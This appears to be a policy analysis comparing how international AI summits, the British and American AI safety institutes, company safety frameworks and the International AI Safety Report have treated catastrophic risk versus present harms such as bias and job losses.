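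China's delegation was smaller than at the Paris summit and made fewer announcements, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain some of the difference. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described China as "all but absent", which is too strong given Chen's speech.

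### What the companies promised

Leading AI companies, including Indian ones, made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures, aiming for "effectiveness of AI systems across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases" (quoted in Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*).

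Both promises could help with present harms. Usage data might reveal which occupations are changing sooner than unemployment figures would, and tests in Hindi or Swahili might catch bad medical advice that English tests miss. But the companies will choose what to publish, and if tests find that a model works badly in Swahili, its users gain no right to a better one. Neither promise deals directly with biological weapons or loss of control. IAPS calls the commitments a retreat from those made at Seoul, though it says companies have kept the Seoul promises unevenly.

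### Criticism from human rights and labour advocates

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) contrasted the summit's language with what Indian authorities were already doing. Amnesty investigated police use of facial recognition in Hyderabad in 2021, and in 2024 it documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that shut thousands of people out of support with food, income and housing. Amnesty wanted binding rules that prohibit technologies incompatible with human rights, and criticised the summits for producing only "soft governance instruments". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports that Amnesty also objected to continued predictive policing.

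In these examples, the state itself runs the harmful software, and a host government has little reason to put its own welfare system on the agenda. The complaints about company influence at Bletchley did not cover this weakness of the summit format.

Konstantinos Komaitis's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that civil society and workers' organisations lacked strong representation at the summit. It also criticised the Declaration for offering no concrete mechanism against bias, misuse of surveillance or job losses, and for ignoring the new UN panel and Global Dialogue. Komaitis acknowledged that earlier summits had not produced binding standards either, and welcomed the attention to AI in health, farming and education.

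The summit was open to the public, but not everyone could take part in its main discussions. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, noted that civil society groups were excluded on the fourth day, when the heads of the large AI companies were there. Perrigo writes that the organisers had restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security, and that the executives spoke to a hall more than half empty. A shortage of seats, the usual defence of a small guest list, therefore cannot explain the exclusion.

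Job losses came up in New Delhi, but Perrigo heard little about the danger to India's own software workers from the coding tools the visiting executives were promoting. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told him she was still waiting for a discussion of "job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists".

### Criticism from safety researchers

People worried about catastrophe saw a widening gap between what company leaders predicted and what governments wrote. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI could arrive within five years. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report. Yet, as IAPS points out, governments did not mention frontier AI in the Declaration. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had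 discussed loss of control, national security and child safety "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks were missing from the official outcome.

Before the summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, a group that organises international talks on AI safety, worried that seven working groups would dilute what began at Bletchley. Stuart Russell thought the most important result was that there were any commitments at all, and hoped that governments would build on them with binding agreements.

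### The Indian government's reply

Indian officials argued that safety, inclusion and access belonged in one programme. The government's Press Information Bureau called the seven subjects "interconnected" in a briefing, and Singh told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". Researchers at Carnegie India made a similar case after the summit. In a podcast introduction, Nidhi Singh said the story that New Delhi had moved away from safety and left frontier risks behind was "not right", according to the Carnegie Endowment.

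There is a good argument for this view. A country that cannot run or test advanced models must rely on others to tell it whether those models are dangerous, so access to computing power and expertise can also improve safety. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, thought that mainstream work on AI safety had neglected expertise and conditions in the Global South. She and several partners planned to launch a research network on AI safety at the summit to correct this. The Trusted AI Commons could also serve both agendas, since it has tools for evaluation and for reducing bias.

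Abhishek Singh's other argument, that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true", was weaker. The participants at Bletchley had been worried mainly about future models, and Transformer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest ones. The Declaration is also poor evidence that India combined the three aims, because it discusses access at length, security briefly, and discrimination not at all.

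### What Switzerland plans for 2027

The Swiss government has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of the Geneva summit in June 2027. BAKOM's two priorities are to use AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The first belongs to the growth and access agenda. The second could cover present harms, catastrophic risk or both. The government has kept the framework open so that it can respond to new developments.

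Switzerland's earlier statements gave more attention to present harms. In November 2025 it planned to make human rights and fundamental rights one focus of the summit, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about forty countries at the UN's Global Dialogue, warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, as La Télé reported. He also said that Switzerland would stress the participation of developing countries in 2027. The August announcement of the two priorities does not mention human rights, surveillance, biological weapons or loss of control.

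Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will coordinate the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and states that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. A series of earlier events, the Road to Geneva, will include consultations open to companies, researchers and civil society, giving them a chance to comment before the summit that most of the speakers at the London Fringe did not have. Alanoca and Okolo ask the Swiss to go beyond consultation by involving civil society in designing the agenda and helping participants who could not otherwise afford the trip or get a visa.

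## Which agenda got institutions, money and commitments?

Signing a declaration requires little of a government, so what governments and companies did afterwards is a better guide to their priorities. Governments set up institutes with technical staff to work on catastrophic risk, and AI companies promised in writing to manage severe risks. The present-harm agenda gained a coalition, a voluntary pledge from employers and part of the work of a large foundation. The British institute that had promised to study bias later dropped the subject.

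### What Britain founded the institute to do

Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore every kind of risk, starting with social harms. Rishi Sunak said the risks ranged from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all".

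The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its first tests would probably cover four areas:

1. Misuse, such as help with cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, or large disinformation campaigns.
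2. Effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy and psychological harm.
3. The strength of the safeguards that are supposed to stop people from misusing a model.
4. Loss of human control over advanced systems.

The department expected to do some of the work on society after a model's release, using records of how people used the model and reports of what had gone wrong. It also considered helping the public report harms.

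The institute had limited powers from the start. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. It studied advanced AI, not the older software behind many hiring and welfare decisions. But it could have tested whether a new chatbot gives worse career advice to working-class users, the kind of bias officials had demonstrated at Bletchley.

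The AI Safety Institute did begin work on social harms. In an early progress report, it announced that it had recruited 23 technical researchers and that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead its research on societal impacts. It also invited grant applications on subjects such as biased AI in transport and emergency services, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025).

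### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. He announced the change at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

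Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later, Kyle argued in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed. He told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government had explicitly cut bias from its AI institute's scope and risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting these risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

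The AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), had a different objection, to the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. She feared that superficial checks could clear frontier models for military use too early, although such models have security flaws and can leak their training data. She also wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic that same day, to explore using its models in public services, while the institute continued to test them. Khlaaf did not mention bias, so her criticism would have applied even if the institute had kept bias in its remit.

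Hogarth was right that security had always dominated, since three of the institute's four original priorities dealt with misuse, safeguards or loss of control. But the institute also worked on the fourth, which had a research director and a call for grant applications. Kyle's claim that nothing had changed is also hard to reconcile with a press release that announced what the institute would stop focusing on.

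The new remit still covered some present harms. Criminals already use AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse, and the institute gained a team to study both. In general, it kept the harms that are crimes and dropped those caused by unfair treatment from employers, lenders or public offices. Some wider social research also continued. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, with Summerfield as its research director, still listed human influence and the resilience of society among its research areas.

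The institute had not dropped the danger of AI escaping human control, although Meyer thought it appeared to have dropped that too. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from people misusing them. By November 2026 loss of control had become the institute's most prominent subject. The institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might improve faster than people's ability to oversee it, though this remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

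### Who took over bias?

In the same letter, Kyle told the committee that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (checks and audits that show whether a system performs as its maker claims). The Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI, opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000 in government funding, less than 1% of the institute's recent yearly budget.

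Both programmes existed before the renaming, so mentioning them did not mean that anyone had taken over the institute's work. A competition can fund a better way to detect bias in hiring software, but it does not make anyone responsible for testing each new frontier model for bias. Fortune asked the government who might now monitor the problem, but it had not replied by the time Meyer's article appeared.

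In July 2026 Burnham broke up Kyle's old department. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government. Online safety and misinformation went to the culture department, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity went to the housing ministry. The fact sheet does not name a department for bias in AI. British regulators can still enforce existing law on equality and data protection, as they could before the institute existed. No public body is known to have taken on the institute's planned tests of advanced models for discrimination.

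### How much Britain spends on each concern

The institute has grown, and in 2026 it reported £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers. It also had priority access to computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and companies let it test leading models before release.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026. It also announced £165 million to protect against biological threats, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them. The government promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare. At that rate, it would take twelve years to spend as much as the institute's increase. The jobs money pays for research and advice, not for compensation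 or new rights.

Some of the biosecurity money would be useful even if AI posed no danger, since better monitoring also helps against natural epidemics, but the difference in funding is still large. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, put the Budget's total at £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, which gives it a diplomatic role that no British body for present harms has.

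Despite its funding, the institute cannot stop a release. According to Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release tests had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. Compulsory testing would benefit both victims of such images and people worried about biological weapons.

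### The American institute

The United States followed Britain in setting up an AI Safety Institute, which Kamala Harris had announced during the Bletchley summit. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

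Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The centre would also look for foreign influence in AI made by America's adversaries. It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems. The American priorities are therefore close to the British ones, which also kept biological and chemical weapons and left out discrimination.

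The American centre has been much weaker. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. A House committee voted unanimously in June to write the centre into law with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre would need.

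Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent head.

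*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that politicians might soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought the White House connection might bring it more money. The report put the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

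Some work has continued through companies. In October Scale AI published a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the American record shows that the catastrophe agenda's gains are fragile, because a government can create an institute after one summit and leave it with little money and no permanent director three years later.

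### The international network

At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. The members planned to work on joint tests of models and shared ways to assess risk, so that a company would not face a different method in every country.

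The first large sum connected with the network was for research on a present harm. Governments and a foundation promised more than $11 million to study the risks of AI-generated content, which include fraud and sexual images made without consent. The subject suited the network because its members could treat it as a technical problem and look for better ways to label or detect fakes. Discrimination by employers is harder to treat this way because the result depends on who uses the software and what the law allows.

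In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British institute and the American centre had already dropped from theirs. The network can agree on methods but has no authority over companies. How much its members spend on joint work is unknown.

### What AI companies promised at Seoul

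Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, and also Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. A framework explains how a company will look for severe risks, what level of risk it considers unacceptable, and what it will do as a model approaches that level.

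Suppose a company decides that a model must not give a novice meaningful help in making a virus. It tests the model during development. If the results come close to the limit, it adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and tests again. If no safeguard keeps the risk below the limit, the company has promised not to develop or release the model. The companies set their own limits, though they agreed to take governments' views into account.

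The companies also promised to prioritize research on the risks frontier AI poses to society, but set no deadline or limits for it. A company could release a model it had found to be unfair to women applying for jobs without breaking any specific promise.

By the end of 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework, several of them only around the time of the Paris deadline. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept or specify what would make them pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

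These criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a low score shows that a company's document is weak, not necessarily that its model is dangerous. A company can also publish a good framework and ignore it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 assessed conduct as well as documents. Its panel gave Anthropic, the highest-scoring of seven companies, a C+ overall, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. The institute campaigns on this danger, so its standards are probably strict, but the two reviews reached similar conclusions.

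The evidence from 2026 is little more reassuring. IAPS had already called compliance uneven. In November, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. A company could therefore follow its framework and still lack safeguards that work.

The Seoul promises have had one advantage over most summit texts, because they were specific enough for outsiders to check.

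### What Paris created

Funders also backed work outside the catastrophe agenda. The largest new fund from the Paris summit was Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest. It began with $400 million in pledges from the French government, philanthropic foundations and companies including Google and Salesforce, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The initial pledges alone are several times the British institute's yearly budget.

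The Current AI initiative's main purposes are to open up high-quality data in fields such as health and education, support open tools, and make AI systems more accountable. The first two belong mostly to the growth and access agenda. For example, a shared set of medical records from many countries might make a diagnostic tool less biased, but it wouldn't help patients the tool had already misdiagnosed. The third purpose is closer to the present-harm agenda. It is unknown how much of the $400 million has been spent, or how much of that went to accountability.

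France and the UN's environment and telecommunications agencies also launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. It started with 37 technology companies, eleven countries and five international organisations. Members want common ways to measure the energy and water that AI uses, and research on reducing both. Membership is voluntary, and there is no known figure for its budget or for any energy it has saved.

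Employers could sign a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work. They promised to consult workers, invest in training, protect health and privacy, and avoid discrimination in recruitment. These promises match British unions' complaints from before Bletchley more closely than anything in the summit declarations. But the pledge sets no limit like the one frontier companies accepted in Seoul, where they promised not to release a model that crosses a stated line. An employer who promises "dialogue" could consult staff about monitoring software and then install it unchanged. It is also unknown whether employers have kept the pledge.

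### The two agendas side by side

The table leaves out spending by existing regulators and courts, which deal with present harms every day but did not come from the summits.

| | Catastrophe agenda | Present-harm agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed public bodies | British institute, with more than 100 technical staff; smaller American centre without a permanent head | None known for bias; observatories study jobs, with staff numbers unknown |
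| Government money | £66 million a year for the British institute, plus £120 million announced in 2026; $10 million for the American centre | £10 million a year to study jobs in Britain; up to £400,000 for the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which predates Bletchley |
| Foundations and mixed funds | Unknown | $400 million pledged to Current AI, mostly for access; amount spent unknown |
| International bodies | Network of institutes; joint budget unknown | Coalition on sustainable AI; budget unknown |
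| Company promises | 20 companies promised safety frameworks, with limits on severe risks | Employers promised dialogue, training and fair recruitment; no stated limits |
| Promises kept | 12 of 20 had published frameworks by the end of 2025; reviewers gave low grades | Unknown |
| Power to compel | None from the summits | None from the summits |

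## How does the International AI Safety Report treat bias and harm to workers?

The International AI Safety Report, a regular expert review of the scientific evidence, has had two full editions. The first, published in January 2025, covered biased AI, AI's effects on jobs and AI-assisted biological attacks at similar length. The second, published in February 2026, still has sections on jobs and biological attacks but no longer has one on bias.

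### Who writes the report, and under what rules

Thirty nations agreed at Bletchley to support a shared, independent account of what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses, according to the AI Safety Institute. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, chairs the project. His team finished an interim edition, the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), in time for the Seoul summit. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, was written by 96 experts and came out shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed that year. The second, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), covers technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the next full edition just before the New Delhi summit.

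Governments take part through an advisory panel. Thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member in 2025. Some were academics and others were officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The 2026 panel has no US member. Bengio and colleagues count 29 nations and the same three organisations on it. Panel members comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says. In negotiations over a summit declaration, by contrast, a single government can refuse to agree until a sentence is made vaguer. This may be why the experts could write at length about racial bias only weeks before governments left bias out of the Paris Statement.

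The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. It can state, for example, that no known method reliably removes bias from a model that sorts job applications, but it cannot call for governments to ban employers from using such a model. It also focuses on technical remedies, so it contains little about a rejected applicant's right to appeal or claim compensation.

The 2025 writing group included Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher known for auditing facial recognition for racial and gender bias, and Chinasa Okolo, who had complained that the main discussions at Bletchley left out data labellers. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who criticises inflated claims about AI, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on social harms. They also included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known people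 warning about loss of control. Raji and Okolo are not in the 2026 writing group, but these four advisers stayed.

The outside organisations that reviewed both editions include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. Neither edition's list of reviewers includes a trade union, and unions were also left out at Bletchley.

### How the 2025 edition classified the risks

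Bengio and the other experts sorted risks into three classes. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do damage through fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unintended failures, which include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks come from AI's widespread use and include effects on the labour market, the gap between countries in AI research, dependence on a few companies, and damage to the environment, privacy and copyright.

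The report sorts risks by cause, not date, so each class includes both harms that had already happened and dangers that might never happen. Bias, which researchers had documented for years, comes just before loss of control, which the experts called hypothetical. The report also gives these topics similar space, with about eight pages on bias, nine each on the labour market and on biological and chemical attacks, and ten on loss of control. Judged by its text, the 2025 edition did better than any summit declaration.

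In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticised the report's experts for not explaining how they chose their list of risks or whether it was complete. He works on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of machines, people and organisations acting together, rather than of a piece of software. He also objected to calling the results of a foreseeable malfunction "unintended harms". This objection applies well to bias. If an employer buys a program knowing that it ranks women's applications lower, calling the result a "malfunction" understates the employer's responsibility.

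The experts also restricted the report to general-purpose AI. They used some studies of narrow systems as evidence and acknowledged that these systems can cause biased hiring decisions, but they did not assess the risks of narrow AI. Critics had objected to a similar restriction at Bletchley.

### What the experts found about bias

The 2025 edition defines bias as "systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews". The definition covers discrimination as well as a chatbot's leaning towards one political party.

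Much of the bias starts with training data. Developers train general-purpose models mainly on English text and Western material, and on books and websites that leave out oral traditions. The experts note that a model built to support pregnant women in rural Malawi will not work as expected if its data came from mothers in Canadian cities.

Design and use add further bias. The experts list nine sources, from data collection to user feedback, and several can affect one product. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might learn from past hiring decisions that favoured men, and the people who label its training data might mark working-class speech as unprofessional. The developer might then test it on American examples and sell it in Kenya. If recruiters mostly clicked on the names at the top of the list, the program would count those clicks as proof that it had ranked the applicants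 correctly.

The experts reviewed evidence published before December 2024 on several kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | Examples from general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Race | Image generators showed too many white people in almost every role, with exceptions such as pastor and rapper |
| Dialect | Language models responded differently to African American English and Standard American English |
| Gender | Image generators usually drew pilots as men and hairdressers as women |
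| Age | When a request gave no age, image generators mostly drew adults aged 18 to 40 |
| Disability | Models misjudged the sentiment of text about disabled people |
| Politics | One system gave more conservative answers in some languages than in others |
| Several traits at once | Models that screened CVs often preferred white women's names to Black women's, but in some tests Black or Hispanic men did worst |

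The evidence is uneven because researchers have studied some groups far more than others. At a leading fairness conference in 2023, papers were twice as likely to deal with race and gender as with age. The experts said the evidence on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups was inconclusive, and they found little research on caste or tribe.

Most of the studies in the table also measured a model's output, such as a stereotyped picture or a lower score, rather than its effect on people. The clearer cases of harm to people come from narrow AI, including health software that underestimated the needs of patients from racial minorities. By early 2025, researchers had firmly established that general-purpose models give biased answers, but they knew much less about how many people had lost a job, a loan or medical treatment because of those answers.

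### Why bias is hard to remove

Developers can try to remove bias before training by balancing the data so that each group appears often enough, during training by changing how the model learns, and after training by adjusting its answers. Many companies combine all three, and the experts reported substantial improvements, but no combination works reliably.

A correction can also create a new bias. In one common training method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones the raters prefer. If the raters are too alike, the model learns their prejudices. A correction can go too far as well. Google's Gemini once drew US senators of the 1800s as women of colour and German soldiers of the Second World War as ethnically diverse, possibly because Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse without anticipating historical requests.

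Part of the difficulty is mathematical. The experts refer to an "impossibility theorem", which suggests that a system may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose a welfare office uses software to select claimants for fraud checks from two groups of 1,000, with 200 cheats in the first group and 40 in the second. The software seems fair in two ways. It catches 75% of the cheats in each group, and 75% of the people it selects from each group are cheats.

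The software selects 200 people in the first group, including 50 who are honest, and 40 in the second, including 10 who are honest. An honest person therefore has a 6.3% chance of being wrongly investigated in the first group (50 out of 800), compared with 1.0% in the second (10 out of 960). As long as the software makes mistakes and the groups cheat at different rates, the office cannot equalise those chances without giving up one of the other two kinds of fairness.

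Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters most, and a better model cannot make that choice unnecessary. But the theorem does not justify doing nothing about bias. The experts cite research showing that a system can often come close to meeting several definitions of fairness at once, and that reducing bias often lowers accuracy only slightly.

### What the experts found about work

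The labour market section is mostly about whether people will keep their jobs and what they will earn. One estimate in the 2025 edition is that today's general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Affected jobs include those that change but don't disappear, such as that of an accountant who finishes a report in half the time and may earn more or less as a result. Another study found that automation threatened twice as large a share of women's jobs as of men's.

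The effect on workers will depend on how fast AI improves, how widely employers adopt it and how much more of the product customers want. If translation becomes cheaper and people order far more of it, translators may keep their jobs. If demand hardly changes, an agency can do the same work with fewer people. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no sudden change.

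The early data could support either view. Four months after ChatGPT's release, one online freelance marketplace had 2% fewer writing jobs, and writers' monthly earnings there had fallen by 5.2%. But among firms that used AI, 27% reported that it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, while only 5% reported any change in their number of employees. More than half of those changes were increases.

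The International AI Safety Report cites studies of earlier layoffs in which people who found new work still earned 5% to 30% less for up to 20 years. Laid-off workers also had a 50% to 100% higher risk of dying in the first year after losing their jobs. General-purpose AI did not cause these layoffs, but there is little reason to expect that losing a job to it would be less harmful. The report found limited evidence for the effectiveness of retraining, which governments promoted a year later in New Delhi.

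One paragraph in nine pages is about workers who keep their jobs. Employers already use narrow AI to assign tasks, monitor productivity and judge performance in places such as warehouses and call centres, often without testing it properly. The experts reported that constant monitoring and workloads set by AI often harm workers' well-being, and were especially concerned about software that influences hiring and dismissal. They did not know whether general-purpose AI would make such management more common. British unions had raised the subject of management by AI before Bletchley.

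The International AI Safety Report covers the people who label data and rate answers for AI companies in its section on the gap between countries in AI research, not in the labour section before it. It calls what they do "ghost work". The experts reported unstable contracts, erratic schedules, heavy workloads and exposure to graphic material that can cause post-traumatic stress. They also noted that the work can provide opportunities in poorer countries. The section on bias mentions the same workers only as a possible source of bias, because they may not understand a joke or meme from another culture.

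### The evidence dilemma

The experts did not tell governments what to do about any of this, but they described an "evidence dilemma" that governments face. AI can change faster than researchers can study it. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may choose a useless or harmful rule, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. Students' use of AI to cheat, for instance, went from negligible to widespread within a year.

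Companies and governments have tried to ease the dilemma by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a response, as in the safety frameworks that companies promised at the Seoul summit. Until tests produce that evidence, a company does not have to pay for precautions that may prove unnecessary.

The evidence dilemma fits catastrophic risk well. It also fits job losses, since retraining schemes take years to build and nobody knows which jobs people should train for. But it fits bias poorly. Researchers had known about biased hiring and facial recognition software long before 2025, so governments that had done little about it could not blame a lack of evidence. Some questions about bias are open, such as how best to measure it, but governments can enforce existing discrimination law without answering them. A report written to help with the dilemma will therefore tend to offer more on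 future dangers than on harms that are already well documented.

### What the 2026 edition kept and dropped

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which they define as risks "that arise at the frontier" of what general-purpose AI can do. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition had also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The table shows what happened to each subject in the 2026 edition, and whether the experts had described it in 2025 as an established harm or as a risk for which evidence was still emerging.

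| Subject | Status in the 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and sexual images made without consent | Established | Kept |
| Unreliable answers | Established | Kept |
| Bias | Established | Dropped |
| Violations of privacy | Established | Dropped |
| Large-scale effects on jobs | Emerging | Kept |
| Cyberattacks and biological attacks | Emerging | Kept |
| Loss of control | Emerging | Kept |
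| Environment and copyright | In neither group | Dropped |
| Human autonomy | No section | New section |

The report also dropped its separate sections on the gap between countries in AI research and on the power of a few companies. This removed its discussion of ghost work, and the new labour section mentions neither ghost work nor the use of software to monitor and dismiss workers. The experts still include one form of unequal treatment, models' weaker performance in languages other than English, but they list it as a limit on capabilities.

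Bengio and colleagues gave three reasons for the new focus. They thought a careful review would be most useful where scientists are least certain, because the evidence dilemma is worst there. They wanted to complement broader assessments, including the work of the UN Scientific Panel. They also pointed to the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments had distinguished the particular risks of frontier AI from broader effects on fairness, human rights and privacy. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the decision followed "extensive consultation", but did not name the people consulted.

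### What the 2026 edition adds on jobs and autonomy

The new labour section has better evidence than the old one. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between overall employment and AI use or exposure. Other studies found that in American occupations where AI can do much of the work, employment had fallen for younger workers since the release of ChatGPT but had held steady or risen for older ones. They also found that British firms with high exposure to AI had slowed hiring, especially for junior posts.

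These findings are compatible, since a law firm, for example, can keep all its solicitors and stop recruiting trainees, which would barely change total employment for a few years. But other causes are possible, and most of the studies measured which jobs AI could affect, not which employers used it. The studies appeared before December 2025, so they cannot cover the more capable AI agents that companies have released since.

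AI's effect on skills and pay in a job depends on which tasks it takes over. If it does the expert tasks, the job becomes easier to enter, so more people find work in it at lower wages. If it does the simple tasks, the remaining work needs more skill, so wages rise and fewer people are employed. If AI could do nearly everything more cheaply than people, some economists expect that new kinds of work would appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation, while others expect a large fall in wages and employment.

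The section on human autonomy covers people's ability to think for themselves and act on their own decisions. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The experts also discuss chatbots that act as friends or partners, which have tens of millions of users. Studies have had conflicting results on whether these chatbots make people more or less lonely.

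Several of these harms had already begun, so the experts were not just replacing present harms with future ones. The experiment on uncorrected mistakes is also relevant to discrimination, because employers and public offices often defend automated decisions by saying that a human checks them. That check offers little protection if the human tends to accept whatever the software suggests.

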